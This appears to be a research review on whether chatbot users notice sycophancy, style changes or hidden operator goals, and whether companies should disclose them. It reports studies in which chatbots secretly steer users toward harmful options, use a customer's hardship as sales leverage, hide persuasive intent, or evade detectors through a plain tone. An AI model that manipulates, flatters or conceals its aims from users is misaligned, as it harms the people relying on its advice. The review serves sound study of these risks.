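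People also had trouble recognising a rational manner when the chatbot was pessimistic, and only 38% to 49% identified it. If an operator asks for plain reasoning about a gloomy subject, users may therefore perceive the result as emotional.

*M2HRI* (2026) reports a similar test with talking robots, in which participants picked the robot that showed a given trait most strongly. They chose correctly more often than the one in three expected by chance for all five traits, including conscientiousness, even though their ratings of how distinguishable the robots were on that trait did not differ reliably from neutral. Asking people to choose can reveal a difference that ratings do not show.

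These tests measure whether people can recognise a style when they are looking for one, which chatbot users seldom are. Two experiments came closer to ordinary use by asking people for their impressions afterwards. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people's written reflections described the AI as objective or unbiased 7% of the time when it was sycophantic and 8% when it was not, a difference that chance could easily explain. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people rated the sycophancy of either a standard or a personalised chatbot from 1 to 9. The standard chatbot averaged 4.60 and the personalised one 4.39, again with no significant difference.

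The researchers compared separate groups, so both results concern whether a style seems unusual. The results suggest that people have no reliable internal standard for how agreeable a chatbot should be. The second result is weaker evidence because the two chatbots may have been about equally sycophantic.

### Telling two versions apart

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 undergraduates tried to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, one with an ordinary chatbot and the other with a chatbot whose system prompt encouraged sycophancy. They had 10 to 15 minutes with each. The researchers didn't mention the difference, but interviewed the students afterwards and asked them to contrast the two chatbots. Most hadn't noticed the excessive sycophancy, although it had made them do much worse. They achieved 49% of the possible improvement on average with the ordinary chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic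 one.

The researchers' tests of the chatbots help explain this. A judging model found the sycophantic chatbot more validating than the ordinary one in 90% of comparisons when the question contained a misconception. On open-ended questions, it chose the sycophantic chatbot in 55% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 43%, which was not a significant difference. The steering therefore showed mainly when a student was mistaken, and a student who doesn't know that an idea is wrong can't tell that the chatbot should have corrected it. A change from chatty to curt affects every reply and should be easier to notice.

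Users can fail to notice even a change they make themselves. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), participants adjusted a chatbot's personality with sliders, and 15 of them (a quarter) reported that this had little effect. Others described vivid changes, such as from "borderline rude" to "respectful". The 15 may have been right, since some settings may have done very little.

The best-known blind comparisons of two chatbots came after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes an anonymous developer's site that showed visitors unlabelled pairs of replies. Visitors voted for the reply they preferred in each of 5, 10 or 20 rounds, then learned which model they had favoured. A slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. VentureBeat doesn't report how many people voted, and people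 surprised by their result may have been more likely to post it.

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI models, ran a more careful comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5. It had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 personal conversations, such as venting or asking for advice. Both models answered under the names A and B, and neither the names nor their order revealed which was which. Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and the rest were ties.

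GPT-4o's lead is too small to show the clear preference that Surge AI reports. Excluding ties, GPT-4o won about 408 conversations and GPT-5 about 366. If people had no preference, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in eight. The two comparisons may also have opposite results because the website told both models to give short, unformatted replies, which would have removed much of GPT-4o's usual manner.

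People in the two comparisons weren't asked which model they were reading, and their preferences are weak evidence of whether they could tell. Someone who picks GPT-4o in 20 rounds out of 20 can evidently tell the models apart, but someone who picks it in 10 may either be unable to or see the difference clearly and like both. The evaluators' comments show that they noticed differences in style. They described GPT-4o as casual and heavy on emoji, and flagged it for sycophancy in 9% of cases, compared with 2% for GPT-5. The website's developer removed the formatting because "else its too easy to see which one is which". That is one person's opinion, but it suggests that users can recognize a model by its layout before they recognize it by its tone.

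There is little evidence on whether users can tell two versions of a chatbot apart, though a proper test would be simple. Participants would read labelled samples from both models, then say which model wrote each of 20 new replies. Random guessing would give 10 correct answers on average and 15 or more only about 2% of the time, so even one person's score would be informative. To test whether people notice a change, researchers would also have to switch models partway through some conversations and ask everyone afterwards whether anything had changed.

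### Influence that users found helpful

The best evidence on whether users notice the purpose of steering comes from research on manipulation. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about money, such as what to buy, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent and rated them again.

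The neutral agent tried to benefit the user. One manipulative agent had a hidden goal of steering the user towards a harmful option. A second manipulative agent had the same goal and a list of established psychological tactics. The researchers asked for feedback afterwards but did not ask whether the agent had an ulterior motive.

| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
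| Financial: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Financial: mentioned signs of influence | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: found the agent helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Emotional: mentioned signs of influence | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for financial decisions: 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the agent that had only a hidden goal. The gap is large either way.)

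Most people thus found the manipulative agents helpful while moving towards options that would have hurt them. The figures for signs of influence are less certain because each group had about 39 people, so 13.2% is about five people and 28.9% about eleven. They are also minimum figures, since participants may have had suspicions they didn't mention. For emotional decisions, the three groups did not differ significantly in how often people mentioned influence.

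This experiment measures whether people recognise a hidden purpose, and it applies only partly to tone. The neutral agent was neutral in its aims but may well have been friendly. The manipulative agents changed their advice as well as their wording, so a careful user could see that a recommendation didn't fit their needs. If an operator changes only the tone, users have no bad recommendation to catch and may find the purpose harder to work out. They may notice the tone itself more easily, though, because it is visible in every reply.

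The harm also differs. A user who doesn't realise that a company has made its chatbot formal has lost some control over the conversation but hasn't necessarily received worse advice. The two cases overlap when a pleasant manner helps to sell a bad option. The agent with a list of tactics most often tried to make the user feel good, which accounted for 46% of its tactics in emotional conversations and 30% in financial ones. Sabour and colleagues did not compare warm and flat voices with the same hidden goal, so their results don't show how much the manner contributed.

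### A plain tone can hide an aim

Programs might find hidden aims that users miss. For *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619,600 replies from 15 models acting as companies' assistants. In one case, an airline customer short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model always recommended the refund when it had no sales goal, but with one in its system prompt, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

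The researchers trained detectors to judge from the conversation alone whether a reply that pushed an option came from an assistant with such a goal. They measured how often a detector scored a reply written with a goal above one written without, so guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained on open sales pitches reached about 95% on similar ones. The same detectors reached 88% on replies from assistants with system prompts to write like a caring friend, but only 48% on replies from assistants with system prompts to give plain facts.

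A calm, factual tone therefore hid the aim from these detectors, probably because they had learned to look for the language of a sales pitch. But training on several other styles, including a different way of hiding the goal, raised the score on plain facts to about 80%. The detectors also remained good at recognising when a reply used the customer's difficulties as a reason to accept an option, so they could identify an exploitative argument but not whether an operator was behind it.

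Two human annotators also struggled to tell whether assistants had been told to hide a goal and write like a balanced adviser. Of 50 replies, one annotator judged 56% correctly, little better than guessing, and the other 66%. A neutral tone therefore doesn't guarantee that the operator's aims are neutral, and users who distrust only gushing chatbots will miss some manipulation.

### What happens when users learn the purpose

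In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested the effect of telling people about a chatbot's purpose. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy using facts and evidence and had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent label saying the chatbot was an AI. A third group saw the label and a warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. They were also shown the position it would argue for and the text of those instructions. A banner repeated the main point throughout the chat.

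| | No notice | AI label | AI label and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the policy (0–100 scale) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Correctly recalled the notice | – | 97.8% | 79.1% |
| Openly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The AI label had no meaningful effect on persuasion, apparently because 98% of people knew they had talked to an AI even without it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, but people would not learn from this that the AI's style had been changed.

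Disclosing the purpose cut persuasion roughly in half. About a fifth of the people who received this notice did not recall it, even though they had to keep it on screen for at least ten seconds before the chat. The effect on those who did recall it may have been larger than the average suggests. The notice raised the share of people who remembered a disclosure of purpose from 1.4% to 79.1%, a difference of 77.7 percentage points, and lowered the average shift by 6.66 points in this analysis. If it affected only the people who remembered it, its effect on them was 6.66 ÷ 0.777, or about 8.6 points. That assumption is doubtful, because a warning can make someone more critical even if they later forget it.

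The chatbot was the same in all three groups, but people who knew its purpose from the notice felt about 5 points colder towards it, on a scale of 0 to 100, than those who saw only the AI label. Their enjoyment averaged 64.2, compared with 66.8 and 68.3 in the other groups. They found the conversation more manipulative but were not significantly angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages.

Warnings can also appear during a conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief. About half used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. DISARM also labelled each manipulative reply with the kind of pressure involved, and users could click to see the exact phrase and the hidden motive.

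People without the warnings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and people with them moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The warnings also lowered trust in the chatbot's good intentions from 5.02 to 3.51 out of 7. Yet users confronted the chatbot about its motives in only 4.6% of their messages, and argued with the content of its advice about six times as often. A company that counted complaints about hidden motives in its chat logs would therefore miss many users who had noticed something and were resisting it.

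Before each reply, the chatbot recorded the tactic it planned to use, which gave DISARM an advantage that a consumer's own warning tool would lack. When two of the researchers labeled replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model hardly agreed with them at all.

### Should companies announce a change of style?

None of these experiments tested a notice about tone, so they can only inform the arguments for and against one. One argument in favour is that the company knows when and why it changed the style, whereas users have to guess, and may blame a change of style for an unrelated fault or miss the change altogether. A notice would also let people correct mistakes. Someone who triggered a sober style by describing a battle in a game could explain that it was only a game and switch back.

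Secrecy also tends not to last, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT's router, and a late discovery can change how people see earlier conversations. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) revealed a chatbot's hidden conversational strategy to 22 people who had been using it. Half of them looked more critically at moments when it had seemed to adapt to them, and three laughed at themselves for having changed their own behaviour to influence it. Most of them, 16, still gave it credit for responding to them.

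The main argument against notifying users is that it makes them less satisfied. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result is the best evidence for this, because only the notice differed between their groups. The effect was small, but their notice concerned a political campaign. In an emotional conversation, users told that the chatbot has become more careful also learn that the company thinks they may be in distress. If most switches are false alarms, most people who receive the message might find it baffling or insulting. Some who were in real distress might stop talking.

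Disclosing steering may also make users too distrustful. The people who used DISARM were right to trust the chatbot less, because it was manipulating them. But if a company announced every harmless change of tone in similar language, users might come to distrust sound advice. They might also stop reading the notices. When Smith and colleagues interviewed people while designing DISARM, participants thought repeated warnings could become a burden and rarely used a panel that kept full details on screen.

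A notice with a button for switching back could also lead people to reject a style that serves them well. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares an objective persona with an ordinary one. When a user pressed them to change their answers to questions about common misconceptions, the objective persona was right 81.9% of the time and the ordinary one 59.6%. But users rated the objective persona less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy. Many would presumably switch back. Leaving out the notice and button would keep them on the more accurate style, but it would deny them a choice that most companies say they want users to have.

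Given these arguments, a company could explain small adjustments, such as fewer emoji, once in the settings. It has a stronger reason to announce a switch in the conversation itself if the switch also changes the model or the advice, or serves the company's interests instead of the user's. The notice should probably give the reason for the switch. The AI label had no effect when people already knew what it disclosed, and users who can see that a reply is colder would likewise gain little from a label that reads "style changed".

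A company could test this by notifying a random subset of users when it switches their style. It could compare the two groups' satisfaction, how many users left the conversation, and how many switched back. If most of those who switched back had triggered the new style by mistake, the notice would be helping users correct the system's errors, but if most had been in real distress, it would be leading them to turn off the safeguard.
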